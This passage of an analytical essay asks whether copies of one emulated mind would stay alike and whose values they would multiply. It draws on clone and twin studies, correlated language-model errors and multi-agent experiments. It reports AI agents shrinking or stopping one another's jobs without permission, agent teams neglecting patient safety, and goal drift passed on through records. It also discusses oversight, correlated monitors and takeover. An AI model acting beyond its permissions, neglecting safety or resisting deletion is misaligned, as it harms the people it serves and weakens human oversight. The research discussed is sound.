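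Adding researchers may also speed up progress less than their numbers suggest. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one participant reported that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Another, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought that scientists had done the easy experiments first. The first measurements on graphene were fairly simple and led to a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment required several delicate layers, precisely placed wires and perfectly smooth surfaces. Emulated researchers might be better organised than human ones, but they would face the same shortage of easy problems.

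### Emulated researchers who design AI

An AI doesn't have to preserve anybody's synapses, so its designers can use whatever methods work, and better methods can bring large speedups. Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. Emulated researchers who wanted a superintelligence would therefore have good reason to stop improving emulations and build something else, as Salamon and Shulman expected.

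Chalmers considers this one of the main ways emulation could speed up the path beyond human intelligence. The researchers could also study emulated brains to learn the principles of intelligence, without scanning anyone else.

High speed would help the emulated researchers less than it seems, because they would have to wait for AI systems to train. A month of training would feel like five months to a researcher running at 5 times human speed. The researchers would also compete with their own experiments for hardware. If each copy needed 20,000 chips, adding one more would occupy a cluster large enough to train a substantial AI system.

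The founder's values could remain unedited on this route, but an emulated designer would still have to build them into the AI. Chalmers expects emulations to share the basic values of the people they come from, including flaws that people at least understand well. He also thinks that the values of each generation of minds may constrain those of the next. The designer would want the AI to care about the right things, but would still face the same technical problem as human programmers do now, and the same choice between written rules, limited ambitions and indirect procedures.

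According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks emulation would probably make the first transition, to machine minds of any kind, less dangerous, but that the later arrival of AI would be a second transition with its own danger. Emulation could extend the lead of whichever group developed it first, letting that group work on AI with little interference and use the extra time for careful testing. Fast emulations could also watch an AI more closely than people can, because they would have more time to think about each thing it did.

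However, if the designers and testers were all copies of one founder, they might share the founder's blind spots. A thousand recent copies of the same engineer could all overlook a problem that a group of a thousand different people would be likely to notice.

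## Studies of clones, twins and copied AI models: whether copies stay alike

A thousand copies of one engineer might all overlook the same flaw in a design. Whether they would still think alike after a year of separate work matters just as much, because copies can form a superorganism only if they keep sharing the same aims. Nobody has copied a person, so the nearest evidence comes from animals with identical genes, human twins, and AI models, which already run in many copies at once.

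### Animals with identical genes

In 2013 Freund and colleagues put 40 genetically identical mice in one complex enclosure for several months. *Social Determinants of Inter-Individual Variability and Vulnerability* reports that the mice came to differ in how widely they explored, and that those that roamed more also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. According to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, roaming explained 20% of the variation in new neurons. A later experiment, *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, tracked 38 female mice for 12 weeks and found that the differences between them grew, as some kept roaming as widely as before while others settled into a smaller range.

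Mice in a shared enclosure might differ because they push one another into different roles. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, tested this explanation with the Amazon molly, a fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. They kept 31 fish apart from birth, another 31 in groups for one week, and 32 in groups for four weeks. At seven weeks old, each fish swam alone in an open tank on four days.

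Consistent differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation in how far the fish swam. Having company early in life made no detectable difference, though the isolated fish shared water and so could smell one another. The clones varied about as much as a related species that reproduces sexually. A follow-up study, *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, concluded that the fish already differ at birth and can keep changing throughout life.

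The animal experiments probably exaggerate how fast copies of an emulation would diverge. Genes don't specify every synapse, so two clones can have different brains by the time they are born. Copies of an emulation, by contrast, would start with the same synapses and memories, because the accidents of early development would have happened only once, in the founder.

These studies do show that differences too small for an experimenter to control can grow into lasting habits. Copies sent to different jobs would have much larger differences in experience. An operator could keep two emulations identical by giving them the same inputs and random numbers, but they would then do exactly the same work, so the second would be useless.

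### Twins

Twin studies compare identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half the genes that vary between people. *Beyond culture and the family*, a review of all published twin studies of values, found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values in most studies.

The figures are clearest for political attitudes. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reports that identical twins' conservatism scores correlated at 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women in a large Australian sample. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.60 means that about three in ten pairs of twins fall on opposite sides of the average, compared with five in ten pairs of strangers. Genetic influence on conservatism appeared only after about age 20. The blog post *All in the genes dba All in the family* (2017) reproduces the abstract of a study of 399 pairs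 of twins aged 7 to 11, in which influences that family members do not share were the main source of variation in values, so even children with identical genes and a shared home can differ considerably.

Part of the measured difference between twins is measurement error. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* points out that what researchers call the "non-shared environment" also includes this error and random biological processes. If people who took a questionnaire twice got scores that correlated at only 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.60 between twins would mean that their underlying attitudes correlate at 0.60/0.8, or 0.75.

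Adult twins have usually shared a childhood home, but copies would also share every memory from before the scan. Two copies who led ordinary lives afterward should therefore stay at least as alike as adult twins. They could still differ considerably, since with a correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation of attitudes within a set of twins is half that of the general population (the square root of 1 − 0.75). A clan that became this varied over several decades would be more united than a nation, but it would hardly behave like one person.

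### How quickly adults' values change

Researchers usually measure values with questionnaires based on a model by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* explains that the model groups ten basic values into four broader kinds. Concern for others is opposite the pursuit of status and power, and openness to change is opposite conservation, which includes security and tradition.

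*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* found that most studies tracking adults' values followed people for three years or less, and that only two covered a large part of adult life. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used German records of a group of highly educated peace activists and a representative sample of the population. It found that values keep changing in adulthood, though more slowly than in youth.

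A person's central values seem to be the most stable. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports that values a person considers highly important change much less than those they consider less important, whereas personality traits show no such pattern. This is reassuring if a founder cares deeply about honesty or other people's welfare, but less so for questions founders have had little reason to consider, such as how to treat other people's copies.

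*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists the usual causes of value change in adults: physical ageing, upheavals such as war or a pandemic, and personal events such as parenthood and retirement. An emulation might not age, but waking up as software with a thousand copies would be a bigger event than any of these. It would also live through its changes sooner. At 10 times human speed, 20 years of adult life would pass in two calendar years, and at 1,000 times human speed they would pass in about a week.

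### Power

Bendahan and colleagues (2015) asked volunteers to lead groups in games played for real money. Leaders could raise their own pay by choosing an option that left the group worse off in total. Those with more followers, or with more options to choose from, took advantage of their position more. Volunteers who scored as honest on a personality test behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power, which is a concern for anyone choosing a founder for honesty.

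The experiments also found the most corruption among leaders who had both high power and high testosterone, a result cited in the review *On power and its corrupting effects*. The hormone's role is less certain. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* found no link between testosterone measured in hair and how much money a large group of young adults shared with another player. That study gave nobody extra power, so it doesn't directly contradict Bendahan's result. The review also cites evidence that standing in a powerful pose raises testosterone, but a larger experiment by Ranehill and colleagues (2015) failed to reproduce this.

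None of these volunteers commanded an army or expected to rule for long, so the experiments are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in an emulation with real power. An emulation would also have no testosterone unless its builders simulated it. Leaving hormones out might make a founder's copies less corruptible, but it would also make them less like the founder, in ways that nobody has measured.

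### Isolation

A fast emulation could be lonely, because people outside would seem to speak very slowly. Companions running at its speed would also have to be emulations. Each would cost at least $40,000 an hour at present prices.

The longest controlled confinement study in the sources on spaceflight is Mars-500, in which six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow between June 2010 and November 2011. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* describes volunteers whom three space programmes had selected and trained together. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that all six finished without major health problems. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 520 days in half a day.

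*Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* found that astronauts' values were very stable from before a mission to after it, except that they placed more emphasis on power afterwards. The study interprets this change as a greater concern for social recognition.

Both groups had companions, regular contact with Earth and a date for going home. A lone emulation might have none of these, so it could fare far worse. The crew members were also different people, so one could break down without the others doing so. If isolation made a founder break down, it would probably do the same to every copy kept in the same conditions.

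### Shared mistakes in AI models

AI companies run the same model in many separate conversations at once, which makes AI the closest existing case of a copied mind. But most studies of shared mistakes compare different models, so they probably understate how often copies make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even different models often give the same wrong answer, especially when they are related or highly accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

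Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept fractions *p* and *q* of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, both accept

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

of them. For 15 openly available models, they trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between families. The table applies these figures to two checkers who each miss 10% of the flaws in a set of designs.

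| Pair of checkers | Correlation of errors | Flaws that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 10 |
| Models from different families | 0.26 | 33 |
| Models from the same family | 0.36 | 42 |
| Copies that make identical mistakes | 1 | 100 |

In the last row, the second checker adds nothing, and adding more would not help. In practice, Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from choosing a model of a different family, because pairs of models varied more in accuracy than in how much their errors overlapped. The difference between a model of the same family and an exact copy is much larger.

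Copies can still produce different ideas if they start from different questions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a claim that language models all write alike. Much of the measured similarity came from the models answering the same prompt, though some remained after the team accounted for this. Different prompting made the answers more varied. A clan could similarly give each copy a different starting point, which would help with brainstorming but would not correct the founder's factual errors.

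### Teams made from one model

Salamon and Shulman expected copies of one person to have fewer conflicts than the same number of strangers. Recent experiments with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, show that copies can still work together badly.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent working alone with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and lower costs.

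With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 16 more of the 28 patients in the test who had sepsis. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points, so a team's behaviour on one task poorly predicted its behaviour on another.

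Each agent concentrated on its own piece of the program, so teams tested the whole less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did. The agents had not begun to give less weight to patients' welfare. Srinivasan and colleagues found an average gap of 24 points across the five models, which fell to 4 when they adjusted for these three behaviours. Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined written safety requirements with one agent that had authority to change any agent's work.

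People neglect shared responsibilities too, so this failure isn't peculiar to copies. But it means that a conscientious founder doesn't guarantee a conscientious clan.

Copies may also come into conflict if they work for different people, as emulations hired out to different employers would. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave several users an agent each and made the agents share a limited resource. Each team apparently ran on a single model, since the results are broken down by model. In one setting, where researchers shared a computing budget, teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent serving everyone. How the copies treated each other depended on the model. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen stopped or shrank one another's jobs without permission several times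 per run, but agents running on Opus 5 never did.

A simpler problem arises when copies need to do different things. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had nine agents choose between a server with room for six jobs and another with room for two. The agents had identical prompts, which included evidence that the larger server was working again. In all 24 groups that ran on Claude Haiku 5.5 and knew that such a recovery would last, every agent chose the larger server, so three jobs failed while the smaller server stood idle. When agents running on two other models were each given a different number, with no instructions on how to use it, they spread out across the servers. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) likewise found that two copies of a model do well in games that reward making the same choice but badly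 in games that reward different ones.

Emulations could avoid this by making a plan before they are copied, such as assigning tasks by serial number. The AI agents in these experiments had no shared past in which to make such a plan.

Even copies that stay alike might not keep an agreement with one another. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. When told nothing about their partner, eight of the nine almost always betrayed it. When told that the partner was 100% similar in its decisions, six always cooperated, while GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 still betrayed it every time. Models that cooperated mostly justified it as the best choice for themselves, because a similar partner would probably make the same choice.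 People also disagree about this reasoning, so some founders' copies might trust one another at once and others' might not. Testers could ask a founder about it before the scan.

### Which changes a reset could undo

An AI model's network normally stays fixed while people use it, so an agent changes mainly through the text it accumulates. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its memories. They gave 50 agents different written personalities, ran them all on one model, and let them socialise for about 65 hours. They then swapped memories between an agent with an authoritarian personality and twenty others. Giving an agent another's memories moved its answers on personality tests about 60% of the way towards the other's, slightly further than giving it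 the other's written personality did.

A reset that removes recent memories should also remove much of the change in character that came with them. In a brain, memory and character depend on the same synapses, so restoring an earlier state would remove all of that change.

Resets should work best against slow change. Adults' values take years to shift noticeably, and the mice took weeks to grow apart, so copies reset every night would hardly drift. But power can alter behaviour within a single laboratory session, which is too fast for a nightly reset to prevent, and a fresh copy placed in the same position would probably react the same way. Alisch and colleagues restarted their society of agents ten times from the same starting point, and 32 of 37 measures of its behaviour came out much the same each time. Some pairs of agents became regular companions in several runs.

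Resets leave any weakness in the saved state untouched, and they can't fix problems caused by how a team divides its work. Srinivasan and colleagues started each run with fresh agents, which amounts to a complete reset, and the teams still neglected safety.

Drift can also survive a reset through written records. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested AI agents told to maximise the profits of an imaginary hedge fund. Recent models kept to the goal under pressure, but often abandoned it after receiving the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from it. In Masumori, Doi and colleagues' *OpenLife* (2026), an AI agent that kept no memory between sessions rebuilt its identity each time from a file that began with a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". A reset emulation would depend on similar notes to continue its work, and might take on its predecessor's grievances along with the facts.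 An operator would therefore also have to inspect or erase the notes.

Drift is hardest to prevent when it comes from learning that the operator wants to keep. A clan that always restarts from the same state falls further behind the world each year. Suppose the operator resets most copies nightly but lets one work for a year without resets, then makes it the new saved state for everyone. After 20 replacements, the clan's values have had 20 years to change, and every copy shares any change, so comparing the copies with one another would not reveal it. The operator would have to compare each new state with the original, using tests of behaviour as well as questionnaires, because power also affected the leaders in Bendahan's experiments who had scored as honest.

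## Arguments about a single founder: whose values would be multiplied

Comparing each new saved state with the founder is useful only if the founder's values were worth keeping. Copying multiplies a person's prejudices and blind spots along with their skills. Somebody therefore has to choose the founder carefully, or the founder will be whoever happens to volunteer.

### Criteria for the first founder

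In *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy try to work out whom to upload first. They consider it inevitable that whole brain emulation will lead to superintelligence, and they compare the choice to deciding what sort of god people would like to have.

One proposal is to choose the founder using the ten values in Schwartz's model: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Research has linked achievement, stimulation and self-direction to satisfaction with life, so the founder would be someone who holds these three values and has been content for a long time. The founder would also value universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and benevolence (concern for the people one meets often), and have little interest in power or tradition.

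Few people fit this description, because Schwartz's model places achievement alongside power and opposite concern for others. The argument from contentment is also indirect, since a happy person may still treat others badly, and an emulation might lose whatever made its founder happy.

Feygin and colleagues draw their method of selecting a founder from how institutions have made other unusual choices. They reject a popular election and prefer to look for the qualities that the legal scholar Norman Dorsen wants in Supreme Court judges, such as impartiality, empathy and wisdom. Like NASA's first astronauts, candidates should volunteer, know some science and go through a long preparation. NASA's preparation lasted a year and included about 570 hours of classes. A founder's preparation would let the project get to know the candidates and give them time to withdraw. The Human Genome Project is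 a warning about consent, because its donors could not take back their DNA sequences once these were public. It also barred its own laboratory staff from donating, in case they felt pressured to.

Feygin and colleagues would choose a founder between 21 and 65 who is compassionate, sociable and good at both finding and solving problems. They exclude people with brain damage, dementia, convictions for violence or any of several psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial and narcissistic personality disorder. They also exclude the research team and its relatives. Applicants would fill in deliberately tedious questionnaires, and the finalists would live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford. In their conclusion, they add experience in AI research to the criteria and say they would prefer to upload a whole team of AI safety researchers at once.

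### Is superintelligence inevitable?

Feygin and colleagues' case for inevitability is brief. They expect an emulation to have perfect memory, to do hours of human thinking in a fraction of a second, and probably to have access to the internet. But a faithful emulation would forget whatever its founder would have forgotten, because its memories would be in simulated synapses. Doing an hour's thinking in half a second requires running 7,200 times faster than a human brain, and present hardware might manage between one and three times. Copying a brain accurately also doesn't make it more intelligent, as Chalmers points out. And if partial brain emulations help AI developers first, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* predicts, the first superintelligence might not descend from any founder.

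The choice of founder would matter even if the first emulations had only a head start, not superintelligence. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, want projects to screen the first people they upload because early emulations would probably have unusual power to shape the society that follows.

Feygin and colleagues also think it highly probable that an emulation that cannot die will eventually turn against people. If so, their proposal to choose a kind founder would only postpone the disaster, and limiting how long any emulation runs would matter more.

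### Would an agreeable person stay agreeable?

Feygin and colleagues would prefer a founder who is passive and dislikes conflict. But people are agreeable partly because they need to get on with others who could make their lives difficult, and a founder whose copies ran everything would no longer need to. A passive founder might also give in to whoever owns the computers, or fail to stop a more aggressive clan. A founder who hates conflict and has enough power to end it might forbid people to disagree. In Bendahan's experiments, power also affected leaders who had scored as honest, so a mild character may offer little protection.

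Power could make some people behave better. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note on the danger of one person or a small group using AI to seize the world, points out that ruthless people often do harm because it helps them get ahead. A ruler with no rivals and plenty of everything would have less reason to do harm. Nobody can observe in advance whether power would make a candidate better or worse. The months of living with researchers would show only how candidates behave when they have no power and know that the judges are watching.

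Screening by diagnosis or criminal record would miss many of the most dangerous people. Althaus and Baumann explain that the malevolent people psychiatrists diagnose are mostly those who have run into serious trouble. The most widely used checklist for psychopathy counts cold traits, such as cruelty and lack of guilt, alongside impulsive ones. Someone who is cold but not impulsive is probably more dangerous than someone who is both, and less likely to have a record. Such a person can also lie on a questionnaire. Former colleagues' reports are harder to fake, although a candidate may have charmed or bribed the colleagues. A brain scan that detected pleasure at other people's pain might be harder still to fool, but nobody has developed a reliable one.

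A search for a founder has one advantage over an election because it needs only a few people from the whole world, so it can still succeed after mistakenly rejecting thousands of decent applicants. If 100 of 10,000 applicants are malevolent, and a strict test catches 90% of them but also rejects half of everyone else, then 10 malevolent applicants and 4,950 others pass. A second test of the same quality leaves 1 malevolent applicant and 2,475 others. This works only if the two tests fail for different reasons, and a sufficiently good liar might pass both.

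### Who would go first without a deliberate choice

Feygin and colleagues plan lifelong care for donors, but the scan would probably kill them. Healthy people with families and careers would have a lot to lose, so an unusually large share of the volunteers would be people who enjoy risk or are already dying.

The first founder might be someone who died long before the scan. Scanning a healthy volunteer would probably count as homicide, but a project could scan the brain of someone who had arranged to have it preserved after death. None of the selection methods would work on such a person, because the dead can't fill in questionnaires, live with researchers or agree to a role that nobody had described to them. Many of these people would have been over 65 when they died, and some would have had dementia. The project might also have no recordings of the living brain to check the emulation against.

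Attitudes to uploading may skew the choice further. In *The dark path to eternal life* (2021), Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues asked 1,007 English-speaking adults to judge a story about a scientist who uploads his mind while his body falls limp. People who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own benefit, approved more of his decision. The correlation was only 0.18, so people with above-average Machiavellianism would have about a 56% chance of also being above average in approval. The researchers had predicted a link with psychopathy, but that link was weak, and they then examined Machiavellianism in an exploratory analysis. The survey also measured moral approval of someone else's decision to upload, not willingness to make that decision oneself.

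Even a weak correlation can matter when volunteers come from the extreme end of a population. If the same correlation applied to willingness, and only the keenest 1% of people volunteered, their average Machiavellianism would be about half a standard deviation above normal. About 6% of them would score as high as the top 2.3% of the general population. Most volunteers would still be unremarkable, but a project that took the first one would be nearly three times as likely to get an extreme manipulator as one that picked a person at random from the general population.

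In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues cite research that found fear of death also predicts approval of mind uploading. Copies of a founder who feared death would make a poor superorganism because they would resist deletion, but they might do almost anything to secure their own hardware.

Self-editing would filter the volunteers again. Trial and error on a brain produces many damaged copies, and someone horrified by creating and deleting them would refuse to begin. The emulations that became more capable would descend from people who weren't troubled by this. Some of those people would be callous and others would sincerely believe that deleting a copy harms nobody, but neither attitude makes someone careful about preserving their values.

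Some selection effects are more encouraging, because people enthusiastic about emulation today often also worry about dangerous AI. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a proposal to upload alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, and to run the emulations at high speed. These founders would at least understand the danger. But if uploading became well known, most people drawn to it by the prospect of living forever would not have this background. Once emulations competed for work, employers would also favour productive founders over cautious ones.

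### What a crowd of copies cannot do

Feygin and colleagues call the copies of a successful emulation "a very large team of scientists". But different scientists notice one another's mistakes. An argument that goes back to Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, shows how much this can help. If *n* people each have a probability *p* of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

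*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The sum covers every *k* greater than *n*/2, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The table shows the result when each person is right 70% of the time.

| Independent people | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 11 | 92% |
| 21 | 97% |
| 101 | over 99.99% |

If a founder is right 70% of the time and 101 copies all reason like the founder, their majority is still right 70% of the time. The copies would also be unanimous, which might make them much too confident. When different people disagree, they at least learn that a question needs more work.

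The number of founders therefore matters much more than the number of copies. Five founders with 20 copies each would cast 100 votes but have only five opinions among them, so their majority would be right 84% of the time at best. If one clan had 51 of 101 votes, the other 50 voters could never change the result, however independent they were.

A majority vote of independent people does worse than copies of one person on questions that most people get wrong. If each person has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, while the copies are right 40% of the time. A founder who had opposed slavery when nearly everyone accepted it would have judged better alone than by taking a vote. But nobody can reliably identify such a person in advance, and many people who reject common opinion are wrong. Real groups also fall short of the table's best figures, because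 people with the same education or culture share many mistakes. A team made up only of AI safety researchers would have this problem.

### From a considerate founder to a cruel one

A decent founder could do a great deal of good. Althaus and Baumann mention autocrats whose policies they consider relatively beneficial, including Marcus Aurelius, Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev. A decent founder might use a clan's power to prevent wars, and might also ask people what they wanted and let them overrule the clan on matters that affected them. Consulting others would supply some of the independent judgement that copies lack, if people dared to disagree openly with such a powerful ruler.

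Other founders would mean well but impose a narrow ideal. *3. Uploading*, an essay in a series on AI and ethics, warns that having human values is very different from serving other people's values. It argues that even a very moral person with superhuman abilities could become an autocrat who manages every detail of other people's lives. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes training an AI to imitate one person until it is effectively an emulation. In the discussion of that proposal, a participant describes some distant ancestors who were free to worship as they chose but left to build communities where nobody could disagree. Such people might do well on tests of honesty and kindness, but a clan of their copies would contain no one to tell them they had gone too far.

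A cruel founder would be much worse. Forethought's note says people may hurt others out of sadism or revenge, motives it considers less likely in an AI. Althaus and Baumann fear permanent rule by someone like Hitler or Stalin, with nobody left to restrain the ruler's sadism. *3. Uploading* adds that torture and thought control would be far more effective in a virtual world. It also argues that virtual palaces probably wouldn't keep a dictator content, because dictators want power over other people and the admiration of their peers.

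A founder could also be admirable when scanned but change later, through editing, isolation or power. This might be harder to stop than ordinary cruelty, because people would have had good reasons to trust the founder. The founder might not object to the change either. In the same online discussion, the proposer argues that people usually endorse the ways their values have changed. A critic replies that this is mostly because the present self does the judging. The critic can imagine becoming, after hundreds of years of value drift, someone their present self would find horrifying.

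How much the choice of founder matters depends on whether different people would eventually agree about what is good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. If so, many different founders might end up pursuing similar goals, as long as they kept learning and did nothing irreversible first. If not, the founder's starting values could permanently determine the outcome.

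### Between extinction and the ideal

Some people who worry about AI built from scratch expect either a superb future or extinction, depending on whether developers give the AI the right goals. Emulation makes intermediate outcomes more likely, because an edited emulation may lose only some of its human values.

A small shift in the founder's priorities does little damage, but the loss of one essential value can eliminate all of the future's value. Suppose a future needs both freedom and safety, and its worth is √(*FS*), where *F* and *S* are the shares of resources that go to each. The ideal split is half and half, which gives 0.5. If drift leads the founder to divide resources 60 to 40, the worth falls to √0.24, or 0.49, a loss of 2%. If the founder stops caring about freedom and gives it nothing, the worth falls to zero.

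Values that directly oppose each other are more worrying. A ruler with enough resources can provide music and mathematics, but cannot satisfy both a wish to help people and a wish to hurt them. If editing weakened compassion and left a desire to dominate, greater intelligence would make the outcome worse.

Emulation also slightly raises the chance of outcomes worse than extinction. An AI indifferent to people might kill them to use their resources, but it would have little reason to keep them alive and miserable, as a vengeful human might. Forethought's note *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* leans towards the view in its title partly because of the possibility of sadism. In the online discussion of the note, one participant recalls that several people had considered the question before and concluded the opposite. Neither side has much evidence about how likely a carefully chosen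 founder would be to turn cruel, but even a small probability matters when the consequences are this bad.

### Several founders

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests emulating more than ten people once the technology is well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some turned out dangerous, the others could band together and enforce rules, as people do now. This works only if no clan has already become strong enough to defeat all the others.

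Choosing founders from one circle would weaken the protection. The author wants the first few groups to be selected for philosophical competence, and the second would include many members of the rationalist community, an online movement interested in reasoning and AI risk. A critic objects that philosophically competent people tend to be atheists, so the founders would not represent humanity and many people would oppose the plan. Feygin and colleagues would recruit worldwide and prefer founders from many cultures, partly because people may find it easier to accept an emulation that resembles them. Each additional founder would require another scan, costing billions of dollars. But a project with enough chips for 20 copies could run four copies of each of five people as easily as 20 copies of one person.

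Several founders with different aims could also bargain. If one cared most about wilderness and another about art, each could give way on what mattered less to them. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists intense concentration of power as one thing that could prevent such trade. It also warns that threats could destroy much of the future's value if anyone carried them out. A malevolent founder might threaten to create suffering because the other founders cared about preventing it.

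### Vetoes, time limits and oversight

A veto lets any founder block an action. The table shows how often unfit founders could control a decision if there are five founders, each with an independent 10% chance of being unfit for power.

| Rule | Unfit founders can force an action | Unfit founders can block an action |
|---|---|---|
| One founder decides | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
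| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity makes a disastrous decision very unlikely, but it often lets one bad founder block good decisions or demand something in return for agreeing. A sensible compromise would require unanimity for irreversible actions, such as changing everyone's saved state, and a majority for the rest. If all five founders were selected in the same way, they would tend to share faults, which would weaken the protection.

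If each emulation had its own vote, a founder could gain votes by making copies. *3. Uploading* therefore proposes one vote per original person, shared by all of that person's copies. A founder with a million copies would then have the same vote as a founder with ten. But the million copies could still use their numbers to seize the computers, so somebody would have to enforce the rule.

Time limits would stop a founder from ruling forever, but they would have to count the emulation's own time. An emulation running at 10 times human speed would experience a four-year term as 40 years, during which it could change or make its position permanent. *3. Uploading* notes that dictators rarely retire because they have made too many enemies to give up power safely, and raises the possibility that the world would be better with a comfortable protection programme for those ready to leave. An emulated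 ruler might likewise need a guarantee that it would not be deleted after retiring. Even with that guarantee, a time limit would not prevent irreversible harm during the first term.

Outside overseers could act sooner. As long as each emulation needs tens of thousands of chips and runs at close to human speed, people can watch what it does and cut the power. But whoever controls the power can also tell the emulations what to do, so several independent institutions would have to share control to avoid recreating the problem of a single founder. *3. Uploading* argues that much more intelligent emulations would need a legal system run by an even smarter AI with no selfish aims. Anyone able to build that AI would already have solved the problem of giving AI safe aims, which many people hope emulated researchers will solve.

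### Are many similar lives worth less?

Multiplying a single founder might be undesirable even if the founder were good and the clan harmed nobody. Kent (2019) asks in *Replication Ethics* whether living the same life many times is worth as much as living many different ones.

In one thought experiment, Alice and several other people are 21, terminally ill and equally admirable. A programmer can emulate the rest of Alice's life *N* times, or emulate *N* different people once each. The emulations are conscious and worthwhile, but each runs in isolation, and nothing they do affects the outside world. The emulations of Alice all receive the same inputs, so they have identical experiences, and none knows about the others. Repeating Alice would be cheaper because it requires only one scan.

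If each life has value *V*, then *N* repetitions of Alice's life and *N* different lives are both worth *NV*, and the option that needs fewer resources seems better. Kent describes two intuitions against this conclusion: that repeating Alice's life adds nothing ("replication futility"), or, more weakly, that it adds less than a different person's life would ("replication inferiority"). For example, if each repetition were worth half as much as the one before, a billion Alices would be worth less than two lives. Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion different individuals would be better, though he doesn't claim to have settled the question. Creating different individuals would also be fairer, since repeating Alice gives her all the lives and everyone else none.

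Kent argues that replication futility should apply to nearly identical lives as well as exact copies. A small glitch that briefly changed how one copy of Alice saw a shade of red would hardly make her life a valuable addition. Value should change gradually as lives become less alike, so many nearly identical lives should be worth at most a little more than many identical ones. Otherwise, an AI told to create as many valuable lives as possible might find the life that needed the fewest resources to run and fill the universe with tiny variations on it.

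To avoid this, someone would have to define how different two lives are. Kent considers a distance *d* between lives, with a rule that lives closer than some small amount must have nearly equal value. That rule compares only the values of individual lives, so he would also need a rule for the total value of a set of lives, given the distances between them. He has no formula for either the distance or the total value.

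Unlike Kent's Alices, the members of a working clan would do different jobs, meet different people and affect the world, so their lives could diverge considerably. His argument applies most clearly to short-lived copies started from the same state and given nearly the same task. But if repeating a good experience adds nothing, repeating a bad one may add nothing either, in which case torturing a thousand identical copies would be no worse than torturing one. An employer could also use the argument to excuse deleting workers, by claiming that the survivors were similar enough.

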